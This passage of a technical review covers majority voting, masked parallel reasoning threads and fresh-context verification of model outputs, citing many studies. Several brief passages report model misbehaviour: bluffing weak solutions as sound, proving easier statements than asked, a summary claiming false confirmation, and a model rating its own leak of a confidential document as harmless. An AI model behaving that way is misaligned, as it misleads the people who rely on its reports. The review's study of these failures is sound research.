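Runs with the ordinary prompt varied between 34 and 42, so a single run of each mixture cannot rule out a gain or loss of a point or two, though a large gain is unlikely. Nitarach's explanation is that a temperature of 1.0 already makes the attempts differ, while the alternative prompts make each attempt weaker. He also cites negative correlations between attempts as evidence that no correlation was left to remove. This evidence fails because his formula gives −1/(N − 1) for every problem with both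 right and wrong attempts, whatever the answers were.

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31.0 problems on average with eight attempts. With 32 attempts it solved 26, because the attempts shared the same five hours and each had less time.

### Votes among different models

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from at least 11 developers on 305 multiple-choice questions, without web access. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, because the models fail together.

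The reported figures support a milder conclusion. The 15 models averaged 0.746, so the vote scored almost ten points above their average, and only four models beat it. It lost to the best model partly because votes from models scoring below 0.6 counted as much as Gemini's. The 98.4% figure also overstates the group's ability, because the questions had four options and 15 independent random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

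Flawed questions also caused some of the shared errors. Two of the ten hardest asked about a resolution that the models had not received, and one contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Two other studies show the same pattern. Fortuna and Bertalanič used half of their questions to choose the best team of five models, then tested that team on the other half. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, combined 17 models that answer questions about images and gave the more accurate models more weight.

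| Study and questions | Average member | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law, 15 models | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, mathematics, science and general knowledge, 5 models | 61.0% | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Bugaud, photographs (VQAv2), 17 models, weighted | 78.7% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Bugaud, composition of scenes (GQA), 17 models, weighted | 57.6% | 64.0% | 64.3% |

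A mixed vote is therefore a good choice when it is unclear which model is best, but if the best model is known, using it alone usually works almost as well as the vote, and sometimes better.

The largest study of shared errors suggests that better models will not automatically make better voting groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, HELM. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the first leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when wrong, as were models of similar size. Pairs of accurate models also made more similar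 mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Models that have little else in common can choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible, so comparing their agreement with random choice overstates how similar they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from how attractive each option is. But if every model chooses the same wrong option, that option wins the vote whether the models learned the mistake from the same text or were each misled by the same wording.

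Each model's confidence also doesn't show whether an answer the models agree on is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found GPT and Claude models choosing the same wrong option on GPQA questions, each with high agreement among its own samples. The study was small, and one comparison used only 12 questions that both models had missed.

Models from different companies often give the same answer even when a question has no single correct one. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of replies. "Sahara" reached 99% and "quartz" 98%. The favourite word in a category averaged 63% of replies, but would have averaged 12% if models had picked among the same words in proportion to how common they are in ordinary text. Since a vote selects the most common answer, replacing copies of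 one model with models from several companies may not change the result.

### Shared errors in numerical estimates

Numerical estimates allow a finer measurement because a group can average them, and errors in opposite directions cancel. A Fermi question, for example, asks for a rough size that nobody can look up directly, such as the length of the line the people of Australia would form if they all joined hands. Fortuna and Bertalanič give 45.7 million metres as the answer. Five runs of Qwen2.5-7B returned 2.5, 2.5, 3, 4 and 25 million. Their geometric mean is about 4.5 million, a tenth of that answer. Four of the runs had lost a factor of ten between their working and their answer, and averaging did not remove this shared error.

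Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated random scatter from shared error across 2.51 million answers. Fifteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered 529 Fermi questions about 350 times each. The study splits the error of an answer, measured in powers of ten, into

error = μ + c_j + u.

The term μ is the model's overall bias. The term c_j is the additional error that all the model's answers to question j have in common, and u is the scatter of the individual answer. If c_j has variance A across questions and u has average variance B, the mean of N answers has an expected squared error of

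μ² + A + B/N.

Only the last part shrinks as N grows. For the median model, A made up 90.6% of A + B, so the average error was only 1.7% lower for teams of thirty than for single answers. The largest reduction for any model was 5.4%. If the errors had kept their size but had random directions on each question, teams of thirty would have removed 74% to 79% of the error. The scatter of different answers to the same question was practically uncorrelated, so the attempts were as independent as sampling can make them, but they were scattered around the wrong value.

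Part of this wrong value came from a tendency common to all 15 models, which overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with a turning point near two million. This tendency explains about 17% of A. With it removed, different models' errors on the same questions still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not identify the cause, which may be similar training text or features of the questions.

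Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of each model alone, several times the reduction from adding extra copies. But the mixture was no better than a team of its best member, and none of 4,928 possible mixtures significantly beat a team made up only of the most accurate model. All the models ran with thinking switched off and a limit of 1,024 new tokens. Current reasoning models, which the study does not test, might give more varied answers, centered on better values.

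### When a vote works

A vote can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong, provided the errors are spread over many different answers. Suppose a model finds the right number in 30% of runs, and its errors are split evenly among fourteen other numbers, with 5% each. The right answer then wins a large vote easily. If the same 70% all fell on one number, the right answer would lose. Arithmetic slips tend to produce scattered answers, but misremembered rules do not. Errors can also spread over more answers when a question asks for a number than when it offers four options.

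If a reliable test for right answers exists, the system can check the attempts in turn and return one that passes, rather than the most common answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that solves a problem in 5% of runs has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty runs, but a vote might never choose that solution. Bay and Yearick give test suites for code and proof assistants for mathematics as examples of such tests. They also warn that a test suite covers only some cases, so a wrong program can pass it.

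Contestants in AIMO 3 had no such test. The organisers reported that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of 50 problems at least once in twenty attempts, substantially more than the 39.3 that Nitarach's vote averaged. The comparison is rough, because the organisers' figure is for the competition's private problems and Nitarach's may be for a different set.

### Other ways to combine the answers

The simplest alternative to counting is to give some attempts more weight. Wang and colleagues weighted each chain by the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length. PaLM-540B then scored 74.1% on GSM8K, slightly below the 74.4% it scored with a plain count, because the model gave right and wrong chains similar probabilities.

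Weights based on past accuracy make more sense when the voters are different models. A common choice, which Bugaud uses as his starting point, is ln(p/(1 − p)) for a model with accuracy p. A model at 90% gets a weight of 2.20 and a model at 60% gets 0.41, so five models at 60% have a combined weight of 2.03 and cannot outvote the one at 90%, as they would if all votes were equal. The formula treats the models' errors as independent, so a mistake shared by five versions of one model still counts five times.

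Bugaud's 17 models came from eight families, including five models from Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy correlated at 0.67 on average within a family and at 0.53 between families. Together, the models had the variety of about 2.9 independent voters, by a measure related to N_eff. On 2.5% of the photograph questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong.

He first let each family settle on one answer and then held a vote among the families. This recovered about a quarter of the questions on which the majority had overruled the best model. But it lost 1.5 points on the easy questions, which made up almost half of the set, so the gain and loss roughly cancelled. Giving strong families still more influence gained a net 0.49 points on the photographs but lost 0.60 on questions about text in images, where the large Qwen family was especially good.

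A trained aggregator did best. It estimated how likely each candidate answer was to be correct, using the number of models and model families that gave the answer and their past accuracy. On the scene questions it reached 66.5%, more than two points above the best single model, so a mixed group can sometimes beat its best member. Training the aggregator required thousands of questions with known answers.

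A language model can also combine the attempts by reading them all and writing one answer. Unlike a vote, it can choose a careful minority over a careless majority, or join a good first half from one attempt to a good second half from another. But every error in the attempts is then in the model's context, and given Cheng and colleagues' results with wrong drafts, those errors may bias its judgment.

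### Products that run parallel attempts

Several companies sell this approach, usually as a model's slowest and most expensive setting. Besides Grok 4 Heavy, the best-known example is Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes how the system generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and may revise or combine them before it answers. Google also used reinforcement learning to train the model to use these longer explorations. The news site The Decoder compares the method to self-consistency, but revising and combining ideas goes beyond a vote. Google's description does not specify how many attempts run, how long they stay isolated, or what chooses the final answer.

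The published scores do not show how much the parallel attempts contribute. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits parallel reasoning for a score of 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, where the system could also run code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists 84.6% on the same test for the February 2026 version and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. These two systems use different versions of Gemini, so the gap reflects both the newer model and Deep Think. To separate these effects, Google would have to publish one model's scores with a single attempt and with many, at the same total cost.

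## Parallel threads inside one model that cannot read each other

The attempts in a vote usually run as separate requests to a model. A model can also write several lines of reasoning, called threads, within a single response, and a mask can stop each thread from reading the others, which makes each one an isolated sub-reasoner. The same model then reads all the threads and writes the final answer, so it is also the aggregator.

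### How a mask isolates threads

A language model reads its context through a mechanism called attention. For the token it is processing, the model computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key for each token in the context. The better the key matches the query, the more the model draws on that token's content. The weight of token j in the processing of token i is proportional to

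exp(q_i · k_j / √d + M_ij),

where q_i is the query, k_j the key, d the length of these vectors and M_ij the mask. A mask value of 0 changes nothing. A value of −∞ makes the weight zero, so the model processes token i as if token j were absent.

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, use such a mask in two phases. First the model writes up to eight threads at once, and each thread attends only to the prompt and its own earlier tokens. Each thread begins with a different marker, which training teaches the model to associate with a different direction. Then the model writes a summary containing the final answer, and now it attends to the prompt and all the threads. With a one-token prompt x, threads a₁a₂ and b₁b₂, and a summary token s, the mask is:

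| Token being processed | x | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| a₁ | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| b₁ | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| b₂ | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary language models already block every token that comes later in the text, which accounts for all the −∞ entries above the diagonal. Isolating the threads adds only four more, where the rows for b₁ and b₂ meet the columns for a₁ and a₂. The threads can't pass information through the prompt either, because the prompt's row blocks both threads.

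Running the threads in parallel adds little waiting time. A graphics processor that generates text spends much of its time loading the model from memory, and one load can serve all the threads. Wen and colleagues found that generating 16 threads took less than twice as long as generating one of the same length.

### Tunnel vision

Wen and colleagues designed ParaThinker to address a problem they call tunnel vision, in which the first tokens of a long chain commit it to a poor approach. To test for it, they collected wrong solutions to 2024 AIME problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They kept the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of each solution and had the model continue each opening 16 times. The longer the opening, the less often the model reached the right answer.

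The model therefore does not fully recover from a bad start, but the experiment doesn't show what makes the start bad. A longer piece of a failed solution is more likely to contain the mistake that ruined it, and an arithmetic error that the model never rechecks would produce the same decline as a poor choice of method.

Giving a single chain more room did not help. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 50.9% with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 49.8% with 128,000. Dividing the 128,000 tokens among eight attempts helped a great deal:

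| Use of at most 128,000 tokens | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Eight separate attempts and a vote | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker with eight threads | 63.2% | 77.0% |

Most of the gain comes from making several attempts, since a plain vote achieves 10.6 of the 13.4 points for the smaller model and 7.5 of the 8.1 for the larger. The comparison also equalizes only the token limits, so a single chain that finishes long before 128,000 tokens uses less computation than the eight attempts.

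The summary stage has a clearer advantage over voting when there are two threads, because a vote cannot settle a disagreement between two answers. In that case, the smaller model scored 54.9% with ParaThinker and 49.3% with a vote. ParaThinker also stops every thread as soon as one finishes, so the summary often draws on one complete thread and several incomplete ones. With eight threads, the smaller model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME this way, and 42.5% when it waited for every thread to finish. Wen and colleagues suggest that keeping the threads equal in length prevents any one from dominating the summary.

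### Masked and unmasked threads

Every version of ParaThinker uses a mask, so its results do not isolate the mask's effect. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared threads with and without a mask. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base to open threads partway through a solution, summarize them and continue. A later thread can read an earlier one in the "Seen" variant, but a mask prevents this in the "Unseen" variant. They trained the masked variant in two ways, one of which sometimes gave an extra reward for using threads.

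| Variant | Average accuracy, four benchmarks | Coverage of 16 attempts, AIME 2025 | Coverage, AIME 2024 | Coverage, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threads | 45.1% | 32.4% | 30.6% | 85.1% |
| Unmasked | 48.9% | 38.9% | 37.1% | 85.0% |
| Masked | 47.1% | 37.8% | 33.2% | 88.9% |
| Masked, extra reward for threads | 46.8% | 42.2% | 31.8% | 91.5% |

The unmasked variant was the most accurate on all four benchmarks, while the masked variant with the extra reward had the best coverage on two of three. Zheng and colleagues conclude that changing the attention mechanism can harm reinforcement learning.

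Their other results suggest that the difference came from the training procedure rather than from isolation. The unmasked variant had an additional round of training on easy school problems. Without that round it scored 46.6%, slightly below the masked variant's 47.1%. The masked variant fell to 38.5% when it was given the same round. The unmasked variant also opened threads in only 27.3% of its answers, so most of its answers had no threads for information to leak between.

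A later reproduction in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order. On an average that combines accuracy and coverage, the masked variant scored 49.3, the unmasked one 48.5 and a model without threads 48.6. Together, the two studies provide no good evidence that a mask alone makes much difference to accuracy.

A mask also cannot protect threads from an error the model makes before opening them. Qian and colleagues give the example of counting the complex numbers that satisfy z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. There are seven, namely zero and six points on the unit circle. Their reproduction of Parallel-R1 made an algebra error and found seven points on the circle, which with zero made eight. It then opened two threads, which both started from the faulty equation and returned eight. The summary reported that all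 paths had confirmed the answer.

This may become more common as training proceeds. Zheng and colleagues found that their model gradually shifted to using threads towards the end of the solution, to confirm an answer it had already reached. Every thread can then read the proposed answer, even if it cannot read the other threads.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Parallel Reasoner*, trained a version of Qwen3-4B to use masked threads in every answer. The model lists short plans, carries out each one in a separate thread, and compares the results in a "takeaway", after which it can begin another round. It averaged 65.0% on eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 62.0% for the same kind of model trained to reason in a single thread. The original model had scored 63.7% before either kind of training, so the threaded version gained only 1.3 points.

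The gain in speed was larger, with the threaded model producing 2.9 to 4.6 times as many tokens per second. If a model also writes more tokens per answer, though, it will not finish its answers that much sooner. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the threaded model's errors to wrong plans that spread through many threads and to threads that grow too long.

### Necessary subtasks and alternative attempts

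How much an error in one thread matters depends on what the thread is for. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes subtask threads from trial threads. In a geometry problem, two subtask threads might each calculate a distance that the final formula needs. Trial threads look for one solution by different routes. To make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10, one thread might try 10 × (9 − 6) − 9, which gives 21, while another tries 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9, which gives 24.

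Suppose four threads each succeed independently with probability 0.8. If they are subtasks, all four must succeed, and the probability of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If they are trials, one success is enough, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The second figure also assumes that the model recognizes the successful thread, which is easy in the number puzzle and much harder in a long proof.

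Zhang and colleagues had a model label the reasoning of nine models on the first 100 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. For every model, trials made up more than half of the steps that could run in parallel, from 50.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. On a set of mathematics problems, the range was 37.1% to 68.5%. The figures for closed models are less certain because they come from summaries of hidden reasoning.

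Parason's own model sends its threads to separate workers instead of masking them. All the trial threads, including those that failed, then return to the main line of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the model ran 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast with its threads in parallel as with them in sequence. In training, a reward for trials raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 82.2% to as much as 84.7%, and a reward for subtasks raised it to 84.2%.

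### Threads that repeat each other

Trial threads are useful only if they take different approaches. Qian and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the similarity of 1,156 pairs of threads from their reproduction of Parallel-R1, and 61.8% of the pairs scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The training had rewarded only correct final answers, so it did not encourage the model to vary its threads.

They then added a small reward for threads that began with different tokens. This is a crude measure of diversity, since two threads can start with different words and still use the same method. The masked variant's average rose from 49.3 to 51.3, and the unmasked variant's from 48.5 to 49.3. Masking's advantage was 2.0 points with the reward and 0.8 without it, which may mean that isolation is more useful when the threads contribute different things.

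Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, call the repetition saturation. They sampled 256 solutions per problem from a model with 7 billion parameters on a hard mathematics competition. The accuracy of a vote stopped rising after about 20 samples, while coverage continued to grow. They describe this with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For threads P₁ to P_N, a question Q and its right answer Y,

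I(P₁, …, P_N; Y | Q) = Σ I(P_i; Y | P₁, …, P_{i−1}, Q).

Each term is what thread i adds to the threads before it, and it shrinks as threads repeat one another. The derivation is flawed because Guo and colleagues treat Y as fixed once Q is known. That leaves no uncertainty to reduce, so every term would be zero. The formula works only if Y is an answer still uncertain to someone who has read the question.

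Their remedy is to give each thread a different outline. The model first writes four outlines in one sequence, so it can avoid repeating an earlier one. Four isolated threads then follow one outline each. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write and follow outlines, and compared it with a version trained to write four threads without them:

| How the answer is chosen, average of six benchmarks | Without outlines | With outlines |
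|---|---|---|
| One thread at random | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Vote | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Summary by another model, Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| Coverage (at least one thread right) | 47.2% | 50.6% |

Much of this gain came from the outlines improving individual threads, rather than from variety. A single random thread improved by 2.9 points, and the vote gained only about one point more than that. The number of distinct answers among 256 samples rose modestly, from 23.5 to 27.6 per question. The outlined threads contained a right answer in 402 cases where the others had none, but the reverse was true in 232 cases.

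Outlines helped only after reinforcement learning. Before it, the model did worse with outlines on every measure in the table, and the vote scored 29.1% with them and 30.4% without. This fits Nitarach's result that different prompts brought no clear gain to a model without special training. Both versions in the OPE experiment used isolated threads, so it does not directly compare outlines with isolation. But outlines and varied openings brought gains of roughly two to four points, more than masking alone brought to Parallel-R1.

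### When most threads are wrong

The isolation ends at the summary stage, where the model reads every thread, including the wrong ones. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, three threads work out which values of x a function accepts. Two find that 12 must be excluded. The third wrongly concludes that another condition already excludes it, but the summary still gives the right answer. A correct summary is harder to produce when the wrong threads outnumber the correct ones.

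Two studies of separate agents measured how often a model finds the right answer when a vote would reject it. In *PoTRE* (2026), a model that read the agents' reasoning found the right answer in 22% to 41% of these cases. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examines the points where the agents' reasoning diverges and reports higher rates, 65% on GSM8K and 82% on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition.

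Such a method can also overrule a majority that was right. When the majority was right, the auditing method kept the right answer in 97.3% of cases on GSM8K and 91.7% on the AMC. It therefore fails on 8.3% of the AMC problems that a vote would get right, but it succeeds on 81.8% of those where a correct minority is outvoted. On the AMC, it beats a vote only if problems with a correct but outvoted minority are at least about a tenth as common as problems with a correct majority.

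Models may not summarize well without training. When Wen and colleagues gave the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model eight threads as ordinary text, it averaged 35.7%, compared with 49.2% for a single chain with the same limit as each thread. They attribute the lower score to the length of the combined text, but wrong threads may also have misled the model, as wrong drafts did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

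Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to combine eight solutions. Averaged over four mathematics competitions, a majority vote scored 42.4%, the untrained model 41.5% and the trained model 46.5%. At least one of the eight solutions was right 54.7% of the time, so training closed about a third of the gap between the vote and that figure. Training only on cases where the majority was wrong hardly helped (41.7%). The model also needed cases where the majority was right.

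The model trained by Zhao and colleagues had its greatest advantage when few solutions shared even the most common answer. When many solutions agreed, it did about as well as a majority vote. That is a good result when the majority is right, but it suggests that the model seldom recovers the answer from a correct thread when many others have made the same mistake.

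## Checking finished work in a fresh context

A model that summarizes eight threads reads all their mistakes along with their good ideas. A verifier can work in a fresh context that contains only the question and one finished solution, not the reasoning that produced it.

### How the loop works

A generator, a verifier and a reviser, often three runs of the same model, handle a solution as follows:

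1. The generator reads the problem, reasons about it and writes a solution.
2. The software copies the problem and the solution into a fresh context and leaves the reasoning behind.
3. The verifier reads both and either accepts the solution or lists its flaws.
4. If there are flaws, the reviser reads the solution and the list and writes a new version, which goes back to step 2.
5. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a version or the system reaches its limit on attempts. A system that reaches the limit can report that it has no answer.

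In the 1900 example, the verifier might receive the line "29 + 31 = 60 days" without the argument for the 29, so it would have to work out the length of February itself. This helps only if the model does not make the leap-year mistake every time.

### Aletheia

Google DeepMind built its mathematics agent, Aletheia, around this loop. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) bases the design on the observation that a suitably prompted reasoning model can recognize flaws it missed while writing if it reads its final output without the thinking tokens.

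They offer two possible explanations. Training may reward guessing and bluffing, so the model presents a weak solution as a sound one. Alternatively, a long chain of thought may make a wrong solution look more plausible to a model that still has the reasoning in its context. In symbols, p(solution | problem, reasoning) may be much higher than p(solution | problem).

These explanations imply different fixes. If the reasoning itself misleads the model, the verifier has to work without it. If the model bluffs because training rewarded it for producing solutions, asking it to look for flaws instead might be enough, even with its old reasoning still in view. Feng and colleagues do not test which explanation is right. They use a separate verification step because it works in practice.

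The results vary greatly with the difficulty of the problems:

| Problems | Answered | Accuracy on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced, 30 proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad | 29 of 30 | 98.3% |
| FutureMath Basic, PhD-level exercises | Fewer than 60% | Over 82% |
| Erdős problems listed as open in December 2025 | 212 of 700 | 31.5% of the 200 that experts could grade |

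Aletheia scored 95.1% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, counting the problem it left unanswered. Google's Deep Think had set the previous best, 65.7%, in July 2025 with an older model. Aletheia solved roughly half of the PhD-level exercises and left many of the others unanswered. Feng and colleagues value this readiness to give up because it spares mathematicians from reading hopeless proofs.

Aletheia also beat Deep Think when both used the same base model and similar amounts of computation. This comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the reasoning from the verifier, because Aletheia also differs from Deep Think in having a verifier, a reviser, new prompts and repeated attempts, and it searches the web in its research work. Testing the fresh context alone would require a version of Aletheia whose verifier also reads the generator's reasoning, and Feng and colleagues report no such version.

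They also gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved in the intended sense. Deep Think solved eight, with about twice the computation per problem. The test favours Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia had already solved, and a second run of Aletheia might also have missed some of them.

The low accuracy on the Erdős problems is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and a share b of the solutions it reads are right. Among the solutions it accepts, the share that are right is

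0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)).

This is 97% if b is 0.8, but only 32% if b is 0.05. The same verifier can therefore look excellent on competition problems and poor on open ones. Revision makes errors more likely because it gives a wrong solution several chances to be accepted. If each of five wrong versions has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the verifier accepts at least one of them 41% of the time.

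Aletheia also tended to choose the easiest reading of an ambiguous question. Of the 63 technically correct Erdős solutions, 50 answered a question that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. A verifier that runs on the same model may interpret the question the same way. The test used a weaker model than the one Google DeepMind had by January 2026, so the error rate applies to the end of 2025.

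### Context contamination in QED

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that writes proofs for research problems. When one session both writes and checks a proof, the model still has its own strategy in its context and tends to accept its own argument. The paper calls this context contamination.

The first attempt used separate calls to the same model for the prover and the verifier. The verifier no longer read the prover's reasoning, but it still shared the prover's tendencies and often missed subtle flaws.

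The final version of QED keeps the contexts separate and gives the verifier narrower tasks. The verifier first compares the statement proved with the original problem word by word, because models sometimes prove an easier statement. It looks up every cited theorem to confirm that the source contains it, and checks that the proof's subgoals add up to the main claim. Only proofs that pass these checks go on to a step-by-step examination. The prover has to mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full.

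When GPT-5.5 served as both prover and verifier in QED, the verifier checked 214 proofs from 18 research projects and accepted 17, all of which experts in the relevant fields also accepted. Zero errors in 17 independent cases would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to 16%, since 0.84¹⁷ is about 0.05. The evidence is weaker than that because QED solved only five of the projects, so several of the accepted proofs probably concern the same problems. The result also doesn't measure how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

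The prover and verifier used the same model, so the improvement over the early attempts did not require a second model. The narrower checks may explain the improvement, or GPT-5.5 may be a better checker than the models An and colleagues started with. They did test some of the checks separately on two probability problems. Without the citation check, one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes.

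### The same work in a used and a fresh context

A cleaner experiment keeps the work fixed and changes only the context in which the model reads it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for bugs in real software and rate from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. They measured how often a working patch got a higher rating than a faulty one, a statistic called AUROC that is 0.5 for random ratings and 1 for perfect ones.

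| Where the model reads the patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a new context | 0.99 |
| In its own previous turn | 0.92 |
| In the response it is still writing | 0.89 |

The ratings of faulty patches rose most, so the model became worse at telling them from correct ones. More thinking did not consistently reduce the bias. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 right after it had leaked the document.

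Most of this difference comes from the patch's position in the conversation, not from hidden reasoning. When the software created the previous turn by inserting only the patch, without the reasoning behind it, the AUROC still fell from 0.99 to 0.92. Merely telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect. Position also mattered in Tsui's tests of the self-correction blind spot. A fresh context therefore helps partly because the model receives the work as someone else's text.

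Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whole reviews rather than ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each of these 30 pieces then received five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. Precision (P) is the share of reported flaws that match a planted error, and recall (R) is the share of planted errors found. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Song calculates F1 for each review and then averages the results.

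| Review | What the reviewer reads | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the request | The request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | The work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that the fresh session was clearly better than all the others. Its significance tests used the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same session 25.7%. In the second run, the same session scored higher.

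In October 2026, Song published a re-analysis that left out the third same-session run. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody can confirm that a model produced them. Without that run, the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review is 1.5 points, which is not significant (p = 0.26). The fresh session still beats a second review in the same session (p = 0.004).

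The experiment is also a weak test of context contamination. Separate sessions planted the errors after the work was finished, so the original conversation probably contained no reasoning in favour of them. A model that has argued itself into a mistake may benefit more from a fresh context than this experiment can show. The scoring is also noisy, because the program that matched reviews to errors looked partly for shared words, and the planted errors were described in Korean while 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English.

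### A second model as reviewer

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether another model would catch errors that Claude missed. Song gave the same 30 pieces of work to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3%, but its lead over Claude reviewing in a fresh session was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 24.0% and 27.0%, no better than Claude reviewing in the original session, so switching to a different model does not help if that model is a weaker reviewer.

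Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), which was significantly fewer (p = 0.006). But on the 29 pieces that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, and this difference was not significant. The mixed pair may have gained as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from its difference from Claude.

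Together, the two models found fewer errors than the 96 or so expected if their findings had been independent, because they tended to catch and miss the same ones. Their findings still overlapped less than those of two Claude sessions. Claude's findings in the original session and in fresh sessions overlapped about as much as findings from repeated runs under one condition. So a fresh context hardly changed which errors Claude found, while using a different model did change which errors were found.

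A second model also makes its own mistakes. Song traced 9.4% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a real feature or tool as non-existent.

### What the reasoning does to a reader

Even a verifier in a fresh context could receive the generator's reasoning along with its answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, compared judges that read only an answer with judges that also read the chain of thought. Qwen3-8B had answered 500 factual questions, and only 23.2% of its answers were right. As shares of the wrong and the right answers, the judges' errors were:

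| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | With reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the reasoning made the weak judge more likely to accept an answer and the strong judges more likely to reject one. Reasoning can contain warning signs that the answer alone does not. Asked who the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns" is, Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album, suggested she might be a fan, and then gave a wrong name. A judge shown only the name would not see this guesswork. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected almost half of the right answers when it could read the reasoning behind them.

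A better writer can mislead strong judges too. Tu and colleagues used judges from three families of open models and three stronger models. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning made all the judges more likely to accept wrong ones.

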